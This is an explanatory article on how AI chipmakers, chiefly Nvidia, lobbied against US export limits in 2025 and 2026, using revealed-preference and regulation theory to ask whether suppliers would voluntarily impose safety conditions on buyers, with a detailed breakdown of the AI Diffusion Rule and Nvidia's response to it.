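# What AI chipmakers' lobbying against export limits shows about the conditions they would set for buyers

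## AI chips, their buyers and the US rules on selling them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Most of those on the open market come from Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, and the US government restricts which foreign customers can get them. In 2025 and 2026, officials and members of Congress issued or proposed further rules that would have capped how many chips other countries could import, given American buyers priority, and required suppliers to track chips after delivery. Nvidia, other chipmakers and their trade groups fought these measures. A company that supplies AI chips could set its own conditions for the companies that use them, including that they develop AI safely. Nobody knows whether a supplier would do so without a law requiring it, and the lobbying record is part of the evidence.

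### Who designs and makes the chips

Training a model essentially means multiplying and adding enormous tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once. Nvidia developed its AI chips from the graphics processing units (GPUs) it first sold for video games. The H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation. Blackwell came next, and its successor, Vera Rubin, has begun to ship.

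Nvidia designs these chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article about Nvidia's rivals on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, says one of Nvidia's main advantages is its hold on TSMC's advanced production lines. The article puts the price of a high-end Nvidia chip at about $30,000 and the profit margin at about 75%. On those figures, a lost sale costs Nvidia about $22,500 in profit. The loss may be smaller while chips are scarce, because another customer will often buy the chip instead.

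Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI chips, also called AI accelerators, according to Huxiu. AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, is far behind. Its data-centre business took in $6.7 billion in the latest quarter it had reported by August 2026, while Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Google and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, also design chips. Google's are called TPUs, and Amazon's main line is Trainium. Meta and Microsoft have their own chips too, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, says they produce far fewer.

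Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts computing power instead of sales. It estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, and that its TPUs supplied almost 4 million of that. The world total was around 20 million, so TPUs alone made up nearly a fifth of it. A 90% share for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with this unless it excludes chips that companies design for their own use. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad, and Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their main source.

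The distinction between chips made for sale and chips made for a company's own use is fading, because Google and Amazon now sell theirs to outsiders. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, from November 2026, describes smaller rivals winning over customers even before Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive that month. A buyer who disliked Nvidia's terms could therefore turn to another supplier. For most buyers, these alternatives would not be enough, because Google and Amazon themselves still depend heavily on Nvidia and would-be competitors admit that they lack its scale.

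### From Nvidia to an AI developer

A Blackwell chip can pass through several companies before it runs OpenAI's models. Nvidia typically sells it to a server maker, often Taiwanese, which mounts it in a rack with memory, cooling and network links. The server maker sells the rack to a cloud company. This might be a giant such as Microsoft or a neocloud such as CoreWeave, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly buys AI chips and rents out their use. The cloud company installs the rack in a data centre, which took CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. OpenAI then rents time on it.

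Nvidia's sale ends with the server maker. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that Nvidia may book the revenue before the cloud company takes delivery. Nvidia's accounts separate direct customers, which buy from it, from indirect customers, which buy through the direct ones. Direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators, as well as some cloud companies and AI developers. Three direct customers, which Nvidia does not name, accounted for more than half of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026 (21%, 17% and 16%).

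Nvidia estimates what its indirect customers spend from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026, the company estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. That leaves 24% for end customers elsewhere or ones Nvidia could not place.

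The AI developer is even further removed from the chipmaker. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), although OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Nvidia reports that one AI company, again unnamed, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue purely by renting from Nvidia's customers. The end user, meaning whoever runs work on a chip, can also change long after the sale, without anyone having to buy new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of roughly 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI.

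Nvidia still has some influence over developers. It put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter to April 2026, and some of that money went to AI developers that may use its chips through the cloud. As an investor, Nvidia can ask for things that a parts supplier cannot. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. A supplier would therefore need to persuade only a few buyers to set terms for most of its chips, but four of those five rent computing power to others and would have to pass the terms on.

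### Export licences and the agency that grants them

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given country or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need one and can approve applications, refuse them, or approve them with conditions. The US banned sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in September 2022, according to Goldman (2025) in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*. To stay within the limits, Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers.

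US export licences can carry detailed conditions. Those Nvidia has received since February 2026 for the H200 cover small amounts for specific customers based in China. Each chip must be inspected in the United States before it goes to the customer, and bringing it into the country for inspection incurs a 25% import tariff. When Nvidia submitted its filing for the quarter to April, it had earned nothing under the licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

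To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it processes (how many binary digits each number takes up):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The operation count is multiplied by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,980 × 8 gives the same TPP. Without the multiplication, a manufacturer could make a chip look stronger or weaker by choosing which figure to quote. The main threshold in the rule BIS issued in October 2023 was 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

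TPP allows comparison between chips from different makers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates Google's seventh-generation TPU at about 2.3 times an H100 on 8-bit operations, which would give it a TPP of around 36,000. TPP can also be added across chips, so a rule can limit a country's total imports as well as the power of a single chip. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. The measure's weakness is that it is based on specifications, while real performance also depends on other things, such as how fast a chip can fetch data from memory.

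### How Congress writes chip rules

BIS can act quickly. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as an "interim final rule", a type of regulation that takes legal force before the government collects public comments, in this case over 120 days. The next administration can withdraw a rule issued this way. A law lasts longer, and chip rules are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US defence bill to which lawmakers attach other measures.

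The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a version of the NDAA, and members add amendments, many of which have little to do with the armed forces. Each chamber normally passes its own version, then negotiators merge the two, and both chambers vote on the result before it goes to the president to sign. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two drafts for 2027 in October. By then, the full House had passed its draft and the Senate committee had approved the other.

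Congress treats the bill as one that has to pass because it funds the military, and a measure inside it can become law without winning a separate vote. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Republicans were looking to use the bill for new limits on chip sales to China, and that lawmakers were pressing for at least four separate chip bills. The negotiators, who do most of their work in private, can also leave a chip measure out of the merged text, so a company that wants to stop it doesn't have to defeat it on the floor of either chamber.

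### Five kinds of buyer condition

A buyer condition is anything other than payment that a chip supplier requires of a customer, before or after delivery. A supplier can set one voluntarily or under a mandate (a requirement in law or regulation). The table groups buyer conditions by what the customer is required to do and matches them with the US measures of 2025 and 2026.

| Kind of condition | What it means for the buyer | US measure that would impose it |
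|---|---|---|
| Limit on quantity or place | It may have only so many chips, or none in certain countries | AI Diffusion Rule (caps by country); AI OVERWATCH Act (limits on sales to China, with more power for Congress over exports) |
| Priority among buyers | It waits until customers with a better claim have had their chance | GAIN AI Act (American buyers first) |
| Tracking after sale | It accepts checks on where the chips are | Chip Security Act |
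| Exclusion of end users | It keeps certain users off the chips, including those who only rent | Remote Access Security Act (Chinese firms renting data centres abroad) |
| Safety condition | It develops or deploys AI in a certain way, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities | None of these |

Real rules mix these categories. The H200 licences, for example, limit quantity and name the customers. Tracking is mostly used to enforce other rules, since a chip's location matters only if some places are off limits.

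The safety condition in the last row concerns what the user does with the chips, while limits, priority, tracking and exclusion all concern where chips go and who has them. Sales records and location checks can't show whether a developer tested its model properly, so the supplier would have to get that information from a company two or three contracts away or rely on somebody else to judge it.

### Why a supplier might fight a rule

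A supplier may oppose a mandate because it dislikes the condition itself, in which case it will not set that condition voluntarily. Or it may accept the condition but object to government control over it, because officials would write the terms, could tighten them later and could punish mistakes. That supplier might put a similar condition in its own contracts, where it can change the wording or drop it. Or it may mainly want to protect its sales. It should then judge each condition by the sales it would lose, whoever proposes it, accepting a location check that nearly all its customers can pass and resisting anything that shuts out a large market.

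Public statements seldom show which motive is at work. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America should always have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Huang, who described himself as chief executive, also said that Nvidia had built and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Yet Nvidia had opposed the GAIN AI Act, which was meant to put American buyers first. If Huang's principle is sincere, Nvidia must have objected to government control or to lost sales, and the testimony is consistent with either. The principle may also have been easy to state while senators were questioning him about chips diverted to China.

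So we should ask which of these motives best explains the opposition to each measure. It is harder to tell from the answers whether a company that fought limits, priority rules and tracking would ever require, without a law behind it, that AI developers work safely in return for its chips. None of the measures contained that condition.

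## What lobbying can reveal about a company's preferences

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what someone chose instead of what they said. Economists developed the idea to study shoppers. It seems to suit chip companies too, since lobbying costs them money and a statement about regulation doesn't. But we can infer a preference only among the options the chooser had, and a company that lobbies Congress isn't picking from a list of buyer conditions.

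### Samuelson's idea

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in a 1938 paper. At the time, economists explained what people bought by the utility, or satisfaction, they expected from it, which nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson wanted to rebuild the theory of demand on observable choices alone, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. If a shopper buys A when B is also affordable, the choice reveals a preference for A over B. The same shopper should then never buy B while A is affordable, because no single ranking of A and B could explain both purchases.

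Later economists used the rule for prediction. They work out a ranking that fits the choices they have seen, then use it to predict choices they have not seen. Using a chipmaker's lobbying to predict how it would treat its customers is similar. The prediction is more reliable when the new choice resembles the old ones, and writing a sales contract is not much like fighting a bill.

A choice reveals a preference only if we know what the options were and what the chooser believed about them. Someone who orders tea in a café with no coffee hasn't shown that they prefer tea to coffee. Beck borrows the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who knew only what Sam ate would conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, and would wrongly expect Sam to eat it that way again.

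Some philosophers think this objection is fatal. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. His target is the strong claim that economics can do without any reference to what people privately want or believe. Interpreting chipmakers' lobbying requires only the weaker claim that choices are evidence about preferences, alongside testimony, internal documents and whatever else is available. That claim survives the objection, but beliefs still make the evidence harder to interpret. A chipmaker may oppose a tracking rule because it thinks foreign customers would stop buying. Even if it is wrong about them, its opposition shows that it cares about sales, but is weak evidence of its attitude to tracking.

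### The sum behind a decision to lobby

The choice a company makes when it lobbies is whether to spend money to change the odds of a law. Call the cost of lobbying *c*, and the profit the company would lose under the law *L*. Let *p₀* be the chance that the law passes if the company stays out, and *p₁* the chance if it lobbies. Staying out means an expected loss of *p₀L*. Lobbying means an expected loss of *p₁L*, plus the cost *c*. So lobbying pays when

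c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

or, in words, when it costs less than the change in the law's probability times the profit at stake.

Suppose a law would block $50 billion of a company's possible sales a year, and half of that would be profit. With $25 billion of profit at stake, the company breaks even on $5 million of lobbying if it lowers the law's chance of passing by 0.02 percentage points (5 million ÷ 25 billion = 0.0002), for example from 40% to 39.98%. The 50% margin is an assumption, and Nvidia's margin on its best chips is probably higher, which would make the break-even shift even smaller. Scarcity would make it larger, because the company could sell some of the blocked chips to other buyers. If it could sell nine-tenths of them at the same price, only $2.5 billion would be at stake and it would need a shift of 0.2 points, but it would probably still spend the money.

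Lobbying spending also puts a lower bound on how much a company values defeating a law, but that bound is very low. A company that spends $5 million expecting to cut the law's chance of passing by one percentage point must think the law would cost it more than $500 million. If it expects a cut of ten points, the figure falls to $50 million. Outsiders don't know what the company expects. Because no campaign can cut the chance by more than 100 points, they can be certain only that the company values defeating the law at more than $5 million. Nvidia took in $5 million in revenue roughly every six minutes in the autumn of 2026.

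The inequality is also limited because it compares the company's expected profits with and without the law, rather than comparing conditions. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: the government mandates a condition, the supplier sets a similar one itself, or nobody sets one. A supplier that lobbies against the mandate prefers at least one of the other two outcomes, but we can't tell which. The outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and the lobbying rules out only the two that put the mandate first. Of the remaining four, two place the supplier's own condition above no condition and two place it below. These two preferences aren't necessarily equally likely, but we need other evidence to tell which one the supplier has.

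### Why companies spend so little

If the stakes are so large and lobbying is so cheap, companies should spend far more than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972 about money in American election campaigns, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) returned to it. Defence contractors and their employees gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. By one estimate, $192,000 of contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. With returns like that, every large company should have been giving, yet 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee, the kind of fund American companies use to donate to candidates.

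Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that the returns are mostly not real, because donations buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether contributions changed votes in Congress, and in about three of every four tests the effect was statistically insignificant or in the wrong direction. They then ran a test on House members from 1978 to 1994, using the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gives members for voting its way. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, changes in business and union donations had no detectable effect on the scores. They concluded that most campaign money comes from individuals who give to take part in politics, much as they might give to a charity.

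These findings concern donations, and lobbying may work differently. Interest groups evidently think it does, since they spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, ten times what they gave through political action committees. But Ansolabehere and colleagues also note that there was little evidence that lobbying influences policy. Their work is also more than twenty years old and predates the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let companies spend freely on independent campaigning.

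How much a chipmaker spends on lobbying depends on *p₀ − p₁* as well as on the profit at stake. A company stops spending when another dollar would no longer change the odds enough to pay for itself. Once its lobbyists have met every senator willing to meet them, more money may achieve nothing, however much profit is at stake, so low spending doesn't show that the company is indifferent. A bill's failure doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, either. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson call it a persistent error in this field to infer that a group had influence because it got the outcome it wanted.

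### Opposing a law and adopting the condition anyway

A company that fights a mandate may still set a similar condition itself, for at least four reasons.

The plainest reason a supplier might oppose a mandate for a condition it wants is that the mandate removes its discretion to make exceptions. Suppose a location check is worth $200 million a year to a supplier because it prevents smuggling scandals, and normally costs $100 million in administration and lost sales. One year in ten, a large customer refuses the check and the cost rises to $5 billion. If the check were voluntary, the supplier would waive it in the bad year and gain an average of $90 million a year. Under a mandate it couldn't waive the check, and would lose an average of $390 million a year. The supplier therefore has good reason to fight the law even though it wants the check. But it would also waive the check when a large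 customer refused it, so the exceptions to a voluntary condition deserve as much attention as the condition itself.

A less flattering version of this argument comes from a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, in which firms profit from letting socially minded employees fix social problems. Some firms in the model do best by lobbying for inefficient rules and then benefiting from being "good citizens" under them. Their good conduct is real, but it depends on bad rules that they helped bring about.

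A supplier may also oppose a law because of the precedent it sets. Unlike a clause in a sales contract, a law gives some office the staff, definitions and legal authority to go further later, and other governments may copy it. If a rule would cost a supplier only $50 million but would raise the chance of a later $10 billion rule by five percentage points, the supplier should fight it as though it cost $550 million. To outsiders who see only the $50 million, the company can seem to be overreacting.

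A company may also adopt a condition to forestall a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats this as a problem of deterrence. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and persuade legislators, and they will do so only if the law would benefit them enough to justify the effort. A company can deter them by voluntarily improving matters until the remaining gain from a law is no longer worth a campaign. The gap between the voluntary measure and the law can be as large as the money and effort a campaign would take, so a disorganised public gets a weaker measure than an organised one. The article also reports that firms in the United States cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew.

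Experiments suggest that companies can weaken support for strict regulation by regulating themselves. According to Political Science Now's *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a team that included the Stanford professors Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz presented voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the pattern carries over to chips, Nvidia acting alone would do less to head off regulation by Congress than Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies acting together.

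A voluntary condition of this kind is only partly voluntary, because it depends on the threat of a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models this dependence. When a regulator is present, the firm regulates itself to keep the regulator out, and activists boycott the firm to bring the regulator in. When there is no regulator, the firm has no law to pre-empt, and only the boycott can pressure it. A condition that a chip supplier adopts while Congress is debating a bill is therefore evidence of how the supplier behaves under threat. Evidence of what it would do without that threat would have to come from whether it keeps the condition if the bill fails.

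The remaining reason is bargaining. A company that could accept a mild rule may oppose any rule, hoping that legislators will compromise. Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, used the passage of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, to show how scholars go wrong when they treat business groups' public positions as their real preferences, and proposed watching how those positions shift as a group's situation changes. If a group starts supporting a mild rule just as a harsh one gains votes, its preferences probably haven't changed.

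Companies sometimes mean their friendly statements. *Misrepresented Interests*, a later study of American business and health insurance, finds that much corporate support for moderate reform was genuine, contrary to scholars who had dismissed it as camouflage, and that companies were deeply divided. It also warns against a "hazardous inferential leap" from the official positions of national business organisations to what businesses themselves thought. The same caution applies to chipmakers, which do much of their lobbying through trade groups whose members sell different products to different customers.

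### Companies that ask for regulation

A company's support for a mandate is no simpler to interpret. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, power over competing and complementary products, and help with fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive because it draws newcomers who share it, while a barrier to entry keeps them out.

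Stigler's main example is the weight limit on trucks. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucking, and every state regulated the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that states had looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average railway journey was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. The pattern was clear for four-wheel trucks but weaker for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

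More recent cases follow the same logic. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed a 2009 law that imposed expensive testing and reporting on the whole industry, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". According to an article in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, larger US firms are more likely than smaller ones to lobby for rules that cost every firm the same, since they can spread the cost over more sales. A bill of $100 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $100 billion in sales, and 10% for one with $1 billion. DuPont, the leading producer of ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1980s, lobbied for a complete ban on them. *Corporate Lobbying for Environmental Protection* (Grey, 2017) explains this as a way to take market share from rivals by investing in a cleaner technology and then lobbying for rules that favour it. *The Enemy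 of My Enemy* (Kennard) gives a similar account of firms that support climate regulation because they can adapt to it more cheaply than their competitors.

None of these companies needed to like the rule for its own sake, and they might not have adopted it alone. A company can prefer a mandate to no condition at all, and still prefer no condition to one that binds only itself, because that drives customers to its rivals. Support for a law, or opposition to it, is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would act without one.

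Stigler's theory does help with Nvidia, though indirectly. A company with most of the market should welcome rules with a fixed cost. If it opposes one, it is probably worried about a cost other than paperwork, most obviously lost sales. Export limits take more sales from companies that sell more abroad, and US rules do not burden a Chinese competitor such as Huawei in the same way, so Nvidia can't expect them to weaken all its rivals. This inference depends on the theory, and Stigler allowed that some regulation simply burdens an industry, though he treated such cases as exceptions. A retrospective, also on ProMarket, says the article "overclaims" in its best-known line, about regulation being acquired by the industry. Exceptions are likely among controls that a government imposes for national security.

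### Three tests for the evidence

A company's possible motives are easier to tell apart if we know which feature of a measure it opposed, whether it offered a substitute, and what it did when it was free to choose. Knowing only that it opposed or supported the measure does not settle what it wants.

| Test | If it dislikes the condition itself | If it dislikes government control | If it is protecting sales |
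|---|---|---|---|
| Feature opposed | Any such requirement on buyers, whoever runs it | Officials' discretion, penalties, or a technical method fixed in law | Whatever shuts out or delays large customers |
| Substitute offered | None, or one that asks nothing of buyers | A similar requirement that the company would run | A version that exempts its important markets |
| Conduct when free to choose | Sets no such condition | Sets the condition and enforces it | Sets it only where few sales are at risk |

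Companies choose their arguments to persuade, so the feature of a bill they attack in public may not be the one that bothers them. Changes to the bill's text can help show whether it is. A company that still opposes the bill after legislators remove the feature it complained about had other objections, while one that drops its opposition probably did not.

A proposed substitute for export limits is stronger evidence of a company's preferences when it would bind someone. If the supplier is willing to enforce it, a contract that lets it stop deliveries to customers who refuse monitoring is therefore better evidence than an optional monitoring tool that customers can leave switched off. Timing also matters, because a substitute proposed the week before a vote is at least as consistent with forestalling or bargaining as with a sincere preference.

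Of the three, only conduct allows a direct comparison between a supplier's own condition and no condition, but it is also the hardest to observe cleanly. In a clean case, the supplier was free to leave the condition out, with no law requiring it and preferably no bill pending. The supplier must also have given something up by imposing the condition, which it doesn't do if it excludes only customers it didn't want anyway. When chips are scarce, even a strict condition may lose the supplier little revenue, so a better test would come when chips were plentiful and a large customer threatened to buy from someone else.

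## The AI Diffusion Rule: caps by country and approved buyers

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The rule capped how much AI computing power most countries could import, but let data-centre owners exceed the caps if they accepted a long list of conditions, ranging from guard patrols to limits on where they could put their chips. The same day, Nvidia issued a statement attacking the rule, so we can compare the statement with the rule's text to see which parts the company objected to.

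### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously required licences for advanced AI chips only when they were going to certain countries, such as China, or to companies based there. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's formal text, extended the requirement to the whole world. It covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. BIS's two main reasons were that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and that a large enough cluster of chips could train a model that helped people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

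Eighteen US allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced few limits under the rule. A company based in one of them could buy chips without a licence if it certified that it would not pass them to anyone outside the group, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most powerful models. The seller had to collect the certificate before shipping. For China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS would keep refusing licences in nearly all cases. All other countries fell into a middle group, the only one subject to the caps. Goldman pointed out that this group included close partners such as Mexico, Poland, Switzerland and Israel.

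A buyer in the middle group could import a small amount each year without a licence if it bought directly rather than through a distributor. To import more, it needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its cap and refuse afterwards. BIS could double the cap for a country whose government promised to protect the chips. A data-centre owner that wanted far more could apply to become an approved buyer (a "validated end user"), with its own allowance in each country. These allowances did not count towards the country's cap.

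The rule set all these limits in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the country cap of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s.

| Limit in the middle group | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
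| Approved national buyer, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national buyer, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

At about $30,000 a chip, the 50,000 H100s a country could buy under the cap would cost $1.5 billion, or $500 million a year over three years. Because the cap measured computing power, it allowed fewer chips as chips improved. A country buying chips 2.3 times as powerful as an H100 would have reached the cap at about 22,000 chips. The cap still left room for serious AI work. If 50,000 H100s ran together at 40% of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the rule's separate control on AI models began, in about two months.

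### What approved buyers had to do

The rule offered two kinds of approval, universal and national. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. National status covered one country at a time and was open to companies from the middle group if their government had an arrangement with Washington. Both kinds of buyer had to follow the 19 numbered points in the rule's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*.

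Each data centre had to meet the security standard the US government sets for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The owner also had to detect tampering, plan for attempts to seize the chips, and agree a shipment security plan with the chip provider. The owner had 30 days to report any chips lost or stolen in transit.

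An approved buyer also could not have ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies. It had to vet everyone with unescorted access to the site and was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces. And it had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips from Chinese companies. That requirement would have helped Nvidia, because a customer that wanted approval could not build its business around Huawei's chips.

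Every February 1 and August 1, the buyer had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility, including any it had lost, moved or resold. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit them. A universal buyer also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. A buyer that broke the terms could lose its approval, and with it the right to import at that scale.

Universal buyers could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed at most 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group and up to 70,000 in a single country in that group, such as Mexico. The 70,000 limit is higher than Mexico's entire country cap, but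 it would still have restricted a company planning a giant data centre there.

Some duties governed how the chips were used. An approved buyer needed permission to train one of the most powerful closed models outside the allied countries, or to rent out its chips for that purpose to a company based outside them. It was also responsible for preventing uses such as censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic data collection. These terms came closer to a safety condition than anything in the later US measures. But they dealt with theft, foreign control and abuse by governments, and a buyer could have met them all without testing any model for dangerous abilities.

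BIS wrote that the country caps would encourage companies to qualify for approval. A company that could import as many chips as it liked would have had little reason to pay for the audits and guards that approval required. Removing the caps would therefore have removed most of the reason for buyers to accept these duties, whether or not the caps' opponents objected to the duties themselves.

### The control on model weights

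The rule also covered the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights can be copied and sent instantly, and anyone with a copy can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It would normally refuse licences for destinations outside the allied countries, although companies based in the United States or an allied country could store weights in most of the world if they met security standards. The requirement also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips covered by US export rules.

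Open models were exempt, and so was any closed model no more capable than the best open one. BIS reasoned that requiring a licence for a closed model would achieve nothing if anyone could download an open one just as good. At the time, it knew of no open model above the threshold. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.

This part of the rule applied to AI developers and cloud companies. It affected Nvidia only indirectly, by influencing where its customers would want to build.

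### Nvidia's statement, claim by claim

Nvidia replied in a blog post by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. Goldman called the post unusually blunt and noted that the company had often left policy arguments to trade associations. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before it was published, according to *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return* (Dangor, 2025).

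The table sorts Finkle's claims by what Finkle was criticizing. Some could go in more than one row, because Finkle never mentioned caps, quotas or groups of countries.

| Claim | What it attacks | How it compares with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Officials would control how companies design and market chips, computers and software | Government control of product design | The rule prescribed no designs, but a chip marketed for data centres faced stricter treatment |
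| The outgoing administration drafted over 200 pages in secret, without proper legislative review | Process | BIS consulted other agencies for a year and asked for public comments only afterwards, which a 2018 law allows |
| The rule restricts mainstream computing and threatens growth worldwide | Caps and the licence requirement | Small orders and most consumer hardware were exempt |
| It rigs markets and stifles competition | Caps | The caps did set in advance how much a country could buy |
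| It does nothing for security, because it controls technology found in gaming PCs | Caps and the licence requirement | It largely exempted chips not meant for data centres |
| It weakens American competitiveness | Caps | Nobody could test this, because BIS never enforced the caps |
| It is already doing harm, 120 days before enforcement | Caps | BIS was to count exports towards the caps from January 13 |

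In the rest of the post, Finkle praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to a return to its policies. He was writing for an incoming government that could scrap the rule, which may explain why he attacked all of it and proposed no substitute.

No claim in the table is about the duties on approved buyers. Finkle did not object to the security standards, chip counts, audits or staff vetting. This is only weak evidence that Nvidia could accept them, because cloud companies would have borne most of the cost, and Finkle did not need to discuss the rule's details in a short post meant to stop all of it. Nvidia may have disliked the duties but thought the caps were a better target.

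Nvidia's opposition to the caps is much easier to interpret. Dangor cites a Reuters report that the company earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States, and the caps limited its sales to potential customers in most of the world's countries. Its complaints about government control may also be sincere, but they would have been more convincing if it had offered to run some of the checks itself.

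### Were the chips mainstream, and would rivals have filled the gap?

The claim about gaming PCs had some basis, because a fast enough gaming card could cross the TPP threshold. But BIS widened an existing exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so that it applied everywhere except to embargoed countries and companies based in them. A shop in Warsaw could have kept selling gaming cards without applying for a licence.

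"Mainstream" fits the data-centre chips better. Hospitals, banks and universities use H100s too, usually by renting them, and the country cap applied equally to their work and to training a frontier model. BIS answered that most such users would fit within the exemption for small orders, which allowed each buyer 1,700 H100s a year, and that the caps let countries develop any model short of the frontier. That answer holds for a university buying its own machines, but it is less convincing for a cloud company with thousands of ordinary customers, which would have had to share the country's cap with everyone else or take on the duties of an approved buyer.

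Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the rule as a balance. He told reporters that it aimed to keep the frontier of AI in the United States and its close allies while the rest of the world still got the hardware to use it. His defense addresses the charge that the rule cut countries off, but not whether BIS had set the caps at the right level.

Finkle only hinted at the argument about foreign rivals when he warned that the rule would squander America's technological lead. The head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, was more direct and spoke of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Those competitors would have had to be mostly Chinese, because the rule covered AMD and Google as well as Nvidia, and also applied to foreign-made chips whose production relied on certain US technology.

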